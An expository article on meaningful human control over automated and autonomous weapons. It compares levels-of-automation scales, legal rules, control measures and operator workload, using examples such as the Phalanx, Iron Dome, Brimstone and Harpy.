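# Meaningful human control as a matter of degree in automated weapons engagement

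## What is meaningful human control over a weapon?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be theirs. Campaigners brought the phrase into diplomacy in 2013 to address weapons that choose and strike targets automatically, and governments have argued about its meaning since. In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act to preserve such control. The same month a United Nations conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

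The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that warships have carried for more than forty years, shows what the argument over human control is about. It is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Suppose the captain has ordered the gun into automatic mode and a sailor at a console can stop it. A missile approaches, and the gun fires and destroys it. The sailor sees the missile's track on the screen and, correctly, does not intervene.

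A sailor who can stop an automated gun from firing has some control over it. But the sailor does not choose the target and may have no time to question it, and if the sailor does not intervene, the outcome is the same as if they had been asleep.

### The stages of an engagement

An engagement is a single use of force by a weapon against one target, from selection to impact or abort. Several steps must come before selection, and they affect what a person can still do afterwards.

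The radar first detects an object. People influence this step mostly in advance, by deciding when to switch the system on and where the ship sails. The computer then tracks the object's course and speed, and the sailor can watch the track and compare it with information from the rest of the ship. Next, the system classifies the object as a missile, an aircraft, a small boat, or nothing of interest. A person can contradict this label only with information that the system lacks or has misread. The system then selects the object as a target.

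Approval is the only stage that exists solely to involve a human, and automatic mode omits it. In manual mode, the Phalanx identifies the threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, so if a sailor reaches the switch two seconds late, it has fired 150 more rounds. The system then assesses the result and stops or continues. An older U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists even "cease fire" among the gun's automatic functions.

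An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. The Phalanx meets this definition even though a sailor can stop it with a switch. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States explained that its own, very similar definition covers systems that an operator can override, and that it wrote the definition to describe weapons like the Phalanx.

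Military writers usually sort the human role by its relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the weapon must wait for human approval of each engagement, on the loop if the weapon goes ahead unless the person stops it, and out of the loop if the person plays no part after activation. The sailor at the automatic gun is on the loop, as a supervisor (someone who watches over one or more automated engagements) with a veto (an order that stops an engagement that would otherwise go ahead). If the gun is switched to manual, the same sailor is in the loop. Navies have a practical reason not to keep it on manual, since automatic modes keep ships and bases from being overwhelmed by many simultaneous threats, as Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) noted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*.

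Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *CNAS Primer on LAWS for UN Delegates* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015) described autonomous weapons as operating without a human "in the loop", which fits a gun whether or not someone is watching it.

### Three rules of the law of war

Much of the debate is about whether people can still obey the law, especially three of its rules, when a machine handles most of these stages.

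Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property. For the ship's crew, the question is whether the fast object on the radar is a missile. Proportionality forbids an attack even on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Rounds that miss a missile are more likely to hit civilians in a busy harbour than on the open sea. No formula determines when harm is excessive. Precautions in attack are the practical steps for applying the other two rules, such as verifying the target, choosing means that spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be aimed at the wrong thing.

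Governments agreed in 2019 that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines", as the United States pointed out in its submission. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* states that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply in full whether a human or an AI system carries out the conduct. The crew of a Phalanx, rather than the gun itself, can therefore break the law. It remains open whether the captain can make the legal judgments once, on switching the gun to automatic, or whether somebody must make them again for every attack.

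### "Over individual attacks"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by the British campaign group Article 36. A minister had assured Parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an uncrewed aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and considered this entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

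Article 36 saw that a government can always point to some human control, because somebody always sets some parameters for a mission. The group judged that "clearly not sufficient" and added the word "meaningful". UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with "meaningful" but notes that others, including the Pentagon in 2012, had already spoken of "human control". States that took up the idea have also used "effective" or "appropriate", in each case to stress, according to Human Rights Watch (2018), that the control should not be illusory.

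Article 36 asked for three things. The operator and those who plan the attack must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human must start the attack through a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The group also tied these demands to "individual attacks". Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but said control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about target, context and effects. The qualifier is important because, without some such unit, the requirement can be met with little real control. If a month of patrolling counts as one attack, one order at the start of the month covers everything. Many people nevertheless dropped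 the qualifier, and UNIDIR soon pointed out that "control" might refer to the weapon, to its critical functions (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) or to each attack.

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea further in a 2016 briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a human who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They then named four required elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context; timely human action and a potential for timely intervention; and accountability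 to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes base their legal argument on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". From this they infer that humans must use their judgement attack by attack, at the tactical level, and that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. The inference is reasonable, but they admit that nobody has settled how close together in space and time several strikes must be to form one attack. If the Phalanx fires at six missiles arriving at a ship within a minute, that might count as one attack or six.

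The element of timely intervention is also loose. They write that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human". No human could intervene at the fast end of that range.

Others left live supervision out of the definition. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) called for people to make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, with enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and for the weapon to be tested and its operators trained. A year later their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2016), added that people must be able to determine when engagements should cease, but that this "does not mean real-time supervision", which cruise missiles also lack. By that definition, most of the control over the Phalanx could lie with the captain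 who switched it on rather than with the sailor.

### Why want control at all?

There are many definitions of meaningful human control, partly because people want control for different reasons. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) complained that the requirement still had little content, and tried to derive that content from three purposes they thought human control should serve.

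One purpose of human control is to catch malfunctions before they lead to an attack on civilians or excessive harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to adversarial testing, in which researchers feed a machine-learning system inputs designed to mislead it. Such systems make strange and potentially catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily notice. This argument assumes that the operator can see the situation and has time to act on what they see.

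Human control also matters for responsibility. A machine may do something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The operator, commander, developer and manufacturer can each plead a limited role or the system's unpredictability, and a court may be unable to establish that any of them had the state of mind that criminal law requires. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks, denies that there is such a gap in responsibility, because personnel are responsible for their decisions to use force whatever weapon they use. This establishes that someone is responsible for activating the weapon, but it does less to show that this person knew of or intended the particular wrong that followed.

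The remaining purpose of human control is to ensure that a moral agent decides. On this view, human dignity requires that a person, not an artefact, make decisions about the life, bodily integrity and property of people caught up in a war, including enemy soldiers. Better engineering cannot meet this requirement, because even a machine that never erred would not be a moral agent.

These purposes do not apply equally to the Phalanx. When the target is a missile with nobody on board, dignity is barely at stake, and the captain who ordered automatic mode can answer for the order. The sailor is there to catch failures. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore accept supervision with a veto, the fourth of five levels of control in their scheme, for exclusively defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome as normally used against incoming rockets. The Phalanx does not fit that description neatly, because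 it can also engage aircraft, helicopters and small boats, which may have people in them.

### Control without judgement

The United States has a more basic objection, that control is the wrong thing to ask for. Its 2018 paper argues that an operator might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon system and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" if he or she only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. This operator is formally in the loop, but the machine is making the decisions.

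The American paper also describes benefits of reducing human control. Automation can take over basic tasks, giving the operator more time to understand the broader situation. Taking control away can even serve human intentions. For example, an Air Force system takes over the aircraft when a crash into the ground is imminent and returns control once the danger has passed, as any pilot would want. The paper suggests that less human involvement may also be more appropriate for the Phalanx, which hits incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. It treats control as a sometimes useful means that should not be "an end in itself". The standard in American policy is therefore "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

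This is a valid criticism of judging control by whether a person presses a button, and campaigners had already made it. Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must involve more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them, and one of Roff and Moyes's two starting premises makes the same point. Someone who approves reflexively has control but not meaningful control, so the example is an objection to requiring only "control", not to requiring "meaningful human control".

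Judgement also needs control. If a supervisor correctly concludes that the blip is an airliner but cannot stop the gun, that judgement has no effect. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) describes control as the mechanism that transmits human judgement into the working of a technology, which seems the better way to relate the two. Most governments have preferred "control", the stronger word. Human Rights Watch (2020) counted at least three-quarters of the states that had spoken on the matter as focusing on it.

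The remaining disagreement is about timing. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in how the machine will perform. They read the American preference for "judgment" as a way to avoid suggesting that weapons need constant human input. But they note that the Pentagon's own directive requires designers to make a weapon stop or seek further human input when it cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended, which is a form of direct control. Lena Trabucco, writing in Just Security, goes further than either camp and treats control as a series of human judgements made throughout a system's life. On her account, examining only what the sailor did in those few seconds is too narrow a test of control.

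### A line or a scale

People read the requirement in two ways and often switch between them. On the yes-or-no reading, a use of force either is under meaningful human control or is not. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, builds this reading into its definition of fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without such control. The reading appeals to anyone drafting a ban, since a prohibition needs to state what it prohibits. Engineering can also seem to support it. Marcel Dickow, as reported in Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*, held that a weapon has no continuum of autonomy, only a switch between automatic and manual.

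The Phalanx does have such a switch. It determines what the machine will do, but not how much the sailor knows, how long the sailor has, or whether a veto would come in time, all of which vary by degrees. Roff and Moyes describe control as a requirement, but they also observe that a commander is likely to be less able to predict outcomes as the technology becomes less predictable, the surroundings more complex, the area wider and the period longer.

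Control can be a matter of degree and still have a boundary. In 2017, Article 36 did not expect a "single hard boundary", and suggested that a system with a broad description of its targets might need tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow description. But it maintained that any state that wants to preserve some degree of control must accept that a boundary exists somewhere. Locating that boundary is difficult, and requires knowing what gives a person more or less control. The sailor at the automatic gun has less control than a shipmate operating it in manual mode, but more than one who has left the room. The same sailor has less control with eight missiles in the air than with one, even if the gun stays in the same mode.

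## How can human control be graded?

The sailor at the automatic gun is easy to compare with a shipmate working the same gun by hand, because only one thing differs between them. Comparing the gun with a guided missile or a drone requires a scale, and the usual terms are too coarse to provide one. For example, according to *Losing control of our humanity*, from the International Catalan Institute for Peace (ICIP), "in the loop" could mean pressing a button to start an attack or merely programming a weapon for its mission.

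### Levels of automation

The scale that most people in the debate now use comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people operate uncrewed submersibles and their mechanical arms, and how that work changes with the degree of automation. Divers were reaching depths at the limits of what their bodies could withstand, and no robot could do the work alone. Engineers wanted a computer to take over chores such as unscrewing a nut while a person on the surface watched and could take back control of the arm.

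Their ten levels describe who decides and who acts. In the wording that later became standard, the computer offers no help at level 1, a full set of options at level 2, a few options at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 it acts first. It always reports what it did at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

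Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later replaced this single scale with a separate level of automation for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system therefore has a profile instead of one number. Two weapons might both require a person's approval before firing and still differ greatly in what that person can know. One operator might watch raw video, while the other sees only objects that software has already selected and labelled.

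Jamieson and Skraaning, human-factors researchers replying to their colleague David Kaber, agree with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how people behave in complex systems. They call the gap between the models' predictions and real-life observations "frustrating", and want research to move from artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face. The caution applies even more to weapons. A level describes how designers planned to divide the work, and the original levels come from a setting where the object being handled, such as a nut on a bolt, stays in place while the operator thinks.

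### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey brought the ladder into the weapons debate. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, wrote for the Geneva talks as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons. He adapted the research on supervisory control into five levels:

1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
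2. A program lists possible targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target, and the attack waits for a person's approval.
4. A program selects the target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

A higher number means less human control. Levels 3 and 4 closely match steps 5 and 6 of the undersea scale. Steps 7 and above all fall into level 5, because whether the machine reports afterwards makes no difference to the target.

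Sharkey considers level 1 ideal, level 2 possibly acceptable and the other three unacceptable. His reasons come mostly from psychology, which distinguishes fast, automatic reasoning from slow deliberation. Deliberation needs attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. A hurried supervisor therefore falls back on automatic reasoning, resolving ambiguous cases without noticing the ambiguity and readily accepting what a computer suggests. The supervisor also builds stories out of fragments, and might mistake people loading muck rakes onto a truck for fighters loading rifles. Automatic reasoning also leaves out missing information, so the supervisor might judge a man firing a rifle to be hostile without looking for the wolf that is after his goats.

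In Sharkey's level 1, the commander has full situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next) at the time of the specific attack. He or she can notice what has changed since the planning, takes an active mental part in the attack, has time to weigh the need for it and the harm it may do, and can quickly suspend or abort it. Sharkey uses these five conditions to define meaningful human control.

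Level 2 could pass if operators actually deliberate over the list, but he worries that an operator short of time will tend to take the target at the top of a ranked list. He thinks level 3 fails because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. He believes experiments have shown this bias at level 3.

Level 4 adds time pressure and reverses the default, so the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes it. Under the law of war, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. A supervisor who is in doubt and does nothing allows the attack, which is why Sharkey says that level 4 undermines the legal presumptions protecting civilians. His rejection of level 5 does not depend on psychology, because that level involves no human reasoning.

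Sharkey's verdicts on levels 2 and 3 are hard to reconcile. He allows level 2 on condition that the operator has time and attention, but rejects level 3 outright, although time and attention would help there too. An officer with half an hour, live video and one proposed target can deliberate more than an officer with twenty seconds and a list of twelve. A level 2 list with only one entry is also effectively a level 3 proposal. There is still some reason to rank level 2 higher, because an operator who has to choose among alternatives cannot simply say yes. But having to choose only makes deliberation more likely, and much of the difference in control that appears to come from Sharkey's levels comes from his five conditions.

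Level 1 has a similar weakness. A gunner who shells a map reference on a colleague's word may know almost nothing about what is there. The attack seems to belong at Level 1, the highest level of human control, because no program proposed the target, yet it fails Sharkey's first condition and probably his second. The short definitions of the levels specify who picks the target but not how much that person knows about it.

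### Rules for choosing a level

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report published by Sharkey's group, Amoroso and Tamburrini keep the levels of control but no longer give each level a single verdict. They argue that earlier proposals went wrong by applying one formula to every weapon. In their view, the Dutch government's proposal was too permissive because it placed human control in the planning of an attack and left the weapon unrestrained after launch. Stricter proposals risked banning defences such as Iron Dome, whose lawfulness no one had disputed.

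They propose a set of "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes a particular use of a weapon by what the mission is, where it happens and how the system works:

- *What* covers whether the weapon attacks or defends, whether people know the targets in advance or the weapon looks for them, and whether the targets are, or contain, people.
- *Where* covers how the surroundings may change, and whether civilians, friendly forces or the enemy's own autonomous systems are present.
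- *How* covers abilities that make behaviour harder to predict, such as loitering (staying in the air over an area until a target appears), learning decisions from data, or operating in a swarm.

The "then" part states the level of control that the law would require for that use.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels differ slightly from Sharkey's. At their level 4, a program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can override it or abort the attack. This level has no fixed veto period before the attack, so it also covers a supervisor who stops an attack already under way. At their level 5, the program works from mission goals that people set during planning or activation. Sharkey's wording omits this human contribution, but including it does not change the verdict on level 5.

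Levels 1 and 2 apply by default. Levels with less human control need an internationally agreed exception for a specific type of weapon and use. Level 3 might be enough for targets that people already know and have mapped, because they made the decision during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Level 3 is also the minimum for weapons that attack people, or occupied vehicles and buildings, in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas. Somebody must still check whether anyone there has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

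Level 4 is only for exclusively defensive systems. Amoroso and Tamburrini include the Phalanx, Germany's MANTIS and Iron Dome in their usual defensive role. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming always count in favour of levels 1 and 2. Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on area and time are so tight that every targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person.

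Some uses fall under conflicting rules. Suppose a loitering weapon searches an empty desert for radar sites that planners have already mapped. The mapped targets favour level 3 and the loitering favours level 1 or 2, and the proposal has no formula for weighing the two. In practice the default applies, so a person must choose the target unless states have agreed otherwise. This is cautious, but until governments agree on an exception for the Phalanx, a captain who switches it to automatic would be breaking the rule, even though Amoroso and Tamburrini think this use acceptable.

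Amoroso and Tamburrini also concede that a level of human control guarantees little by itself. Operators need training in the system's limits, information they can interpret, and an explanation of why the machine proposes what it does. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that a person may be unable to follow events at all when defences must respond in a split second. They suggest special displays for these systems, such as ones that use colour to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile.

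### Control in several dimensions

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, starts instead from the problem that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so its user does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. Control measures reduce this unpredictability or compensate for it. They should leave the user reasonably certain of the attack's effects and still exercising judgement and intent. The report distinguishes three kinds of measure.

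Limits on use restrict what types of target a weapon may attack, over what area, for how long and with how much explosive force. They include fail-safes, such as a mechanism that destroys a missile if it leaves its area. Prior limits are limits on targets, area, duration or the number of engagements that people set before activating the weapon. States disagree about whether prior limits can replace a later human decision.

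Some measures control the environment where a weapon is used rather than the weapon itself. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships away, and an army can fence off a minefield. Users can also restrict a weapon to places with no civilians to begin with. These measures will often fail in towns.

Human-machine interaction covers what a person can do while the weapon operates. Boulanin and colleagues list four types of deliberation about a target, which correspond to levels 1 to 4 of the ladder. They also consider what the user can see of the target, how well the user can predict the weapon's behaviour, and how long an order takes to reach the weapon, which can be anything from milliseconds to minutes. They warn that if people rubber-stamp the machine's calculations, weapons of the second and third types may be autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

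In June 2019 the project brought experts to Stockholm to work through realistic hypothetical scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination of measures suited every scenario. Weapons that target people would probably need human-machine interaction every time, because a fighter can surrender at any moment, and fences and time limits don't protect one who does. Weapons that target objects might not need live supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the other measures made it certain enough that nobody protected by the law was at risk. Boulanin and colleagues expect users to need all three kinds of measures in most foreseeable cases.

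A fence controls the situation in which a weapon is used rather than the weapon itself. Roff and Moyes asked negotiators which of these human control applies to. The ladder measures a person's part in choosing the target, whereas the SIPRI and ICRC measures concern people's control over the consequences. A weapon can involve little of one and much of the other. For example, a weapon that can recognise only one class of warship, released for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, leaves little to chance even if nobody is watching it, while a supervised weapon in a crowded city may leave a great deal to chance.

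This is an advantage of the dimensional view if control is meant to prevent accidents. It is less clearly an advantage for people who want control because they think a moral agent should decide who dies. To them, an empty sea makes the attack safer without making the decision any more human. The SIPRI and ICRC report partly addresses their concern by requiring judgement and intent as well as certainty about effects, but a user could satisfy one requirement much better than the other.

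### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) asked what any control measure would have to achieve. They drew on theories of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons, and proposed two conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. "System" here includes people and procedures as well as the machine. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its effects.

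Both conditions can be met to different degrees. Tracking improves as a system responds to more of the reasons that matter, in more kinds of situation. A missile that flies on when an ambulance pulls up beside its target tracks those reasons worse than one whose operator can see the ambulance and steer the missile away. Tracing improves as the responsible person understands more about the weapon. A commander who has trained with it for a year and knows how it fails meets this condition better than one who has only read about it.

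Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, has given a more exact definition of a related kind of control. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if he or she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if the commander gives the order and does not occur otherwise. This is a yes-or-no test, but replacing "all" with a proportion makes it a graded one. Suppose that activating a weapon destroys an enemy radar, and nothing else, in 95 of 100 similar situations, and that the radar survives in all of them if nobody activates the weapon. The commander then has a good deal of control over the outcome, though less than with a weapon that succeeds in 99.

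On either account, a supervisor matters only to the extent that they change what happens. Someone who approves everything does not improve the tracking, and a well-designed weapon that nobody watches might do better than a badly designed one with a person at the console. The tests are hard to apply because somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant and which situations count as similar, and in a war the enemy tries to create situations nobody has foreseen.

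### Four weapons compared

Whether human control is graded on a ladder of levels or along several dimensions affects how real weapons rank. Four examples are a missile that a soldier has locked onto a chosen tank, a British Brimstone missile searching a marked area for vehicles, an Israeli Harpy drone circling in search of enemy radars, and an Iron Dome battery.

Amoroso and Tamburrini place the missile locked on a tank at level 1, because a person picked the target before firing. They also place at level 1 a salvo fired at a particular line of tanks, in which the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. The person has chosen the group, and which missile hits which tank is a detail. They treat Iron Dome as a level 4 weapon.

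Brimstone is harder to place. In its autonomous mode, the operator marks out a "kill box" and the missile finds and attacks a target inside it. The missile cannot loiter, so an operator who does not want to waste it must be convinced that the box contains valid targets. Even so, Amoroso and Tamburrini find a "missing link" between the person's decision and the particular vehicle the missile hits. They call the case borderline and would not make an exception for it. By the definitions of the levels, Brimstone belongs at level 5, since nobody approves the target or can veto it. The Harpy also belongs there. It can search for hours (up to nine for a newer version) and dives on a radar it detects.

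The tank missile therefore ranks first on the ladder, Iron Dome is three steps below it, and Brimstone and the Harpy tie for last. The table lists these levels alongside the three kinds of measure for each weapon in its usual role.

| Weapon | Level | Limits on use | Environment | Human-machine interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile locked on a tank | 1 | One chosen object, one short flight | Enemy ground, observed just before firing | A person chooses the target but usually cannot recall the missile |
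| Brimstone in a marked area | 5 | Certain vehicles, a small area, one short flight | Enemy ground, with recent evidence of targets | A person chooses the area |
| Harpy | 5 | Radars that are transmitting, a wide area, hours of searching | Enemy ground that may change during the search | A person chooses the area |
| Iron Dome | 4 | Rockets and shells in flight, but on standby for long periods | Airspace that the defender watches and can partly close | A person supervises and can veto |

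Brimstone and Harpy, which tied at the bottom of the ladder, can now be told apart. Brimstone scores much higher on area, duration and knowledge of the surroundings. Its operator has recent evidence about a small area, and the missile will strike or miss before much can change, whereas six hours into a Harpy's flight, a mobile radar may have moved next to a hospital. Harpy may score higher on target type, because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, while a vehicle's shape is easier to mistake.

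Iron Dome also moves up, because it attacks objects with nobody inside them, in airspace the defender can monitor, and because it is the only one of the four that a person can normally stop during an engagement. The soldier who fires the missile locked on a tank can usually do nothing if the crew climb out with their hands up while it is in the air. The missile therefore fails Sharkey's fifth condition, a means of rapidly aborting the attack, although it is on the level he calls ideal.

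On their own, the dimensions give only a partial ranking of weapons. One weapon is clearly under more control than another if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. By that test, the missile locked on a tank is under more control than Brimstone, but few other comparisons are certain. Iron Dome is ahead of the tank missile on environment and the power to intervene, but behind it on the choice of an individual target. Ranking these two overall requires deciding how much each dimension counts, which depends on why one wants control. Someone worried about accidents could reasonably put Iron Dome first, while someone who wants a person to choose each target would put the tank missile first.

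The difference between Brimstone and a missile whose target a person has chosen has mattered to soldiers as well as scholars. An earlier version of Brimstone had only the autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan. Those who wrote the rules judged that the area limits were not enough for that campaign. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modified missile that a person could guide to a selected target by laser.

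### What kind of scale is it?

The ladder is an ordinal scale, in the terms the psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced in 1946. It puts the levels in order, like finishing places in a race, but the distance between two levels has no defined size. Renumbering the levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 would lose no information.

This rules out averaging the levels. Suppose one patrol has two engagements, at levels 1 and 5, and another has two at level 4. Their averages are 3 and 4, so the first patrol seems to have kept more control. If level 5 is renumbered as level 10, the averages become 5.5 and 4, and the second patrol seems to have kept more, although nothing about either patrol has changed. Counting the engagements at each level avoids this problem because renumbering doesn't change the counts. The first patrol still had one engagement without any human involvement, and the second had none.

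The number of levels is a matter of convention too. Sharkey's level 5 combines four levels of the undersea scale. If he had kept them separate, his scale would have had eight levels, and a supervisor with a veto would have been in the middle instead of second from the bottom.

The gap between two levels also varies with the circumstances. At level 3 the attack goes ahead only if the operator approves it, while at level 4 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it. A supervisor with ten minutes to veto can check almost everything that an approver could, so the difference may hardly matter. With two seconds, level 4 is close to level 5. The order of the levels holds only if other things are equal, because a supervisor with ten minutes and a good view may have more control in substance than an approver with five seconds and a blurred view.

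A legal rule may only need levels of control to be ranked. A rule such as "nothing below level 2 without an exception", which is the form of Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, does not depend on how far apart the levels are. Roff and Moyes asked whether there is a fundamental threshold of necessary control. A ranking can express such a threshold but cannot show where it should be set. The SIPRI and ICRC approach requires more than a ranking, because if a smaller area is to make up for weaker supervision, someone has to judge how much smaller it must be. Boulanin and colleagues leave that judgment to a case-by-case assessment and do not specify how much of one measure makes up for less of another.

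A level also doesn't reflect how busy the supervisor is. The sailor at the automatic gun stays at level 4 whether one missile is coming or eight.

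## How many engagements can one person supervise?

With eight missiles in the air, the sailor has eight engagements to watch in about the time available for one. Whether that is too many depends on how long each takes to examine and how long the others can wait. Estimates of how many machines one person can handle range from one to about a hundred. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, points out that U.S. civil aviation rules let a person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. In trials for the Pentagon's research agency, one commander directed a swarm of about a hundred robots. The estimates differ so much mainly because "handling" a machine can mean anything from flying it to telling it which building to search.

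### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines or engagements that one person can handle effectively at once. The usual formula, which roboticists devised for ground robots, uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring its performance back to that level.

Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. During those 60 seconds its operator can attend to four other drones for 15 seconds each, and then the first one needs attention again. One person can therefore handle five drones. In general:

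*fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Researchers still use this measure. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, describes fan-out as the way to estimate the largest fleet one person can control. But the calculation assumes that no two drones need attention at the same moment and that the operator switches between them instantly.

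Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped both assumptions. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two drones need help together, one of them waits in a queue. A drone may also wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add these two delays together as waiting time and put them in the denominator:

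*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

Interaction time already includes the time the operator spends thinking about a drone's problem. If each interaction in the example also involves 15 seconds of waiting, the fan-out falls from five drones to three (60 / 30 + 1).

The revised formula counts a drone's waiting time as work for the operator. This is odd for drones in a queue, because the operator is working on another drone while they wait. An operator could keep more than three drones going if their waiting did not matter, but Cummings and Mitchell think it does, because a waiting drone is performing below standard and may be in danger. They offer the formula as a cautious upper limit, not a forecast.

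### Four drones and a veto

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulation where each participant supervised four armed drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Twelve people took part, nine of them serving officers or officer cadets. After at least 90 minutes of training, each ran two half-hour missions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with thirteen.

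Each participant used one of four kinds of computer support, with three people in each group. One group had a table of times and targets, and another had the same information as a visual timeline. For the third group, the computer also pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested how to relieve them. For the last group, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

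Most of the delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed help. This unnoticed waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in queues. Including the delays cut the estimated fan-out by 36% for operators with a veto and by up to 67% for those with other kinds of support. Operators who received suggestions did worst, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

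An earlier report on the same experiment, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan's *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005), found that the veto group performed best on several measures but had more cases in which a drone wrongly destroyed a friendly target. These operators had the most spare capacity, judged by fan-out, yet made more of the mistakes that a veto exists to prevent. With three people in each group, this result is only a warning, but it shows that a high fan-out need not mean good control over each attack.

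### Queues

An engagement needs one decision and is then over, whereas a drone on a long mission needs attention repeatedly. For engagements, a supervisor's utilisation, the share of their time taken up by tasks that need attention, depends on how often engagements arrive and how long each takes to examine.

If six engagements arrive every minute and each needs 20 seconds of thought, the supervisor has 120 seconds of work to do in every 60, a utilisation of 200%. One person can examine at most three of the six, with no time to rest or look around. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance was significantly worse above 70% utilisation. At 70%, the supervisor has 42 seconds of working time per minute, enough for two engagements.

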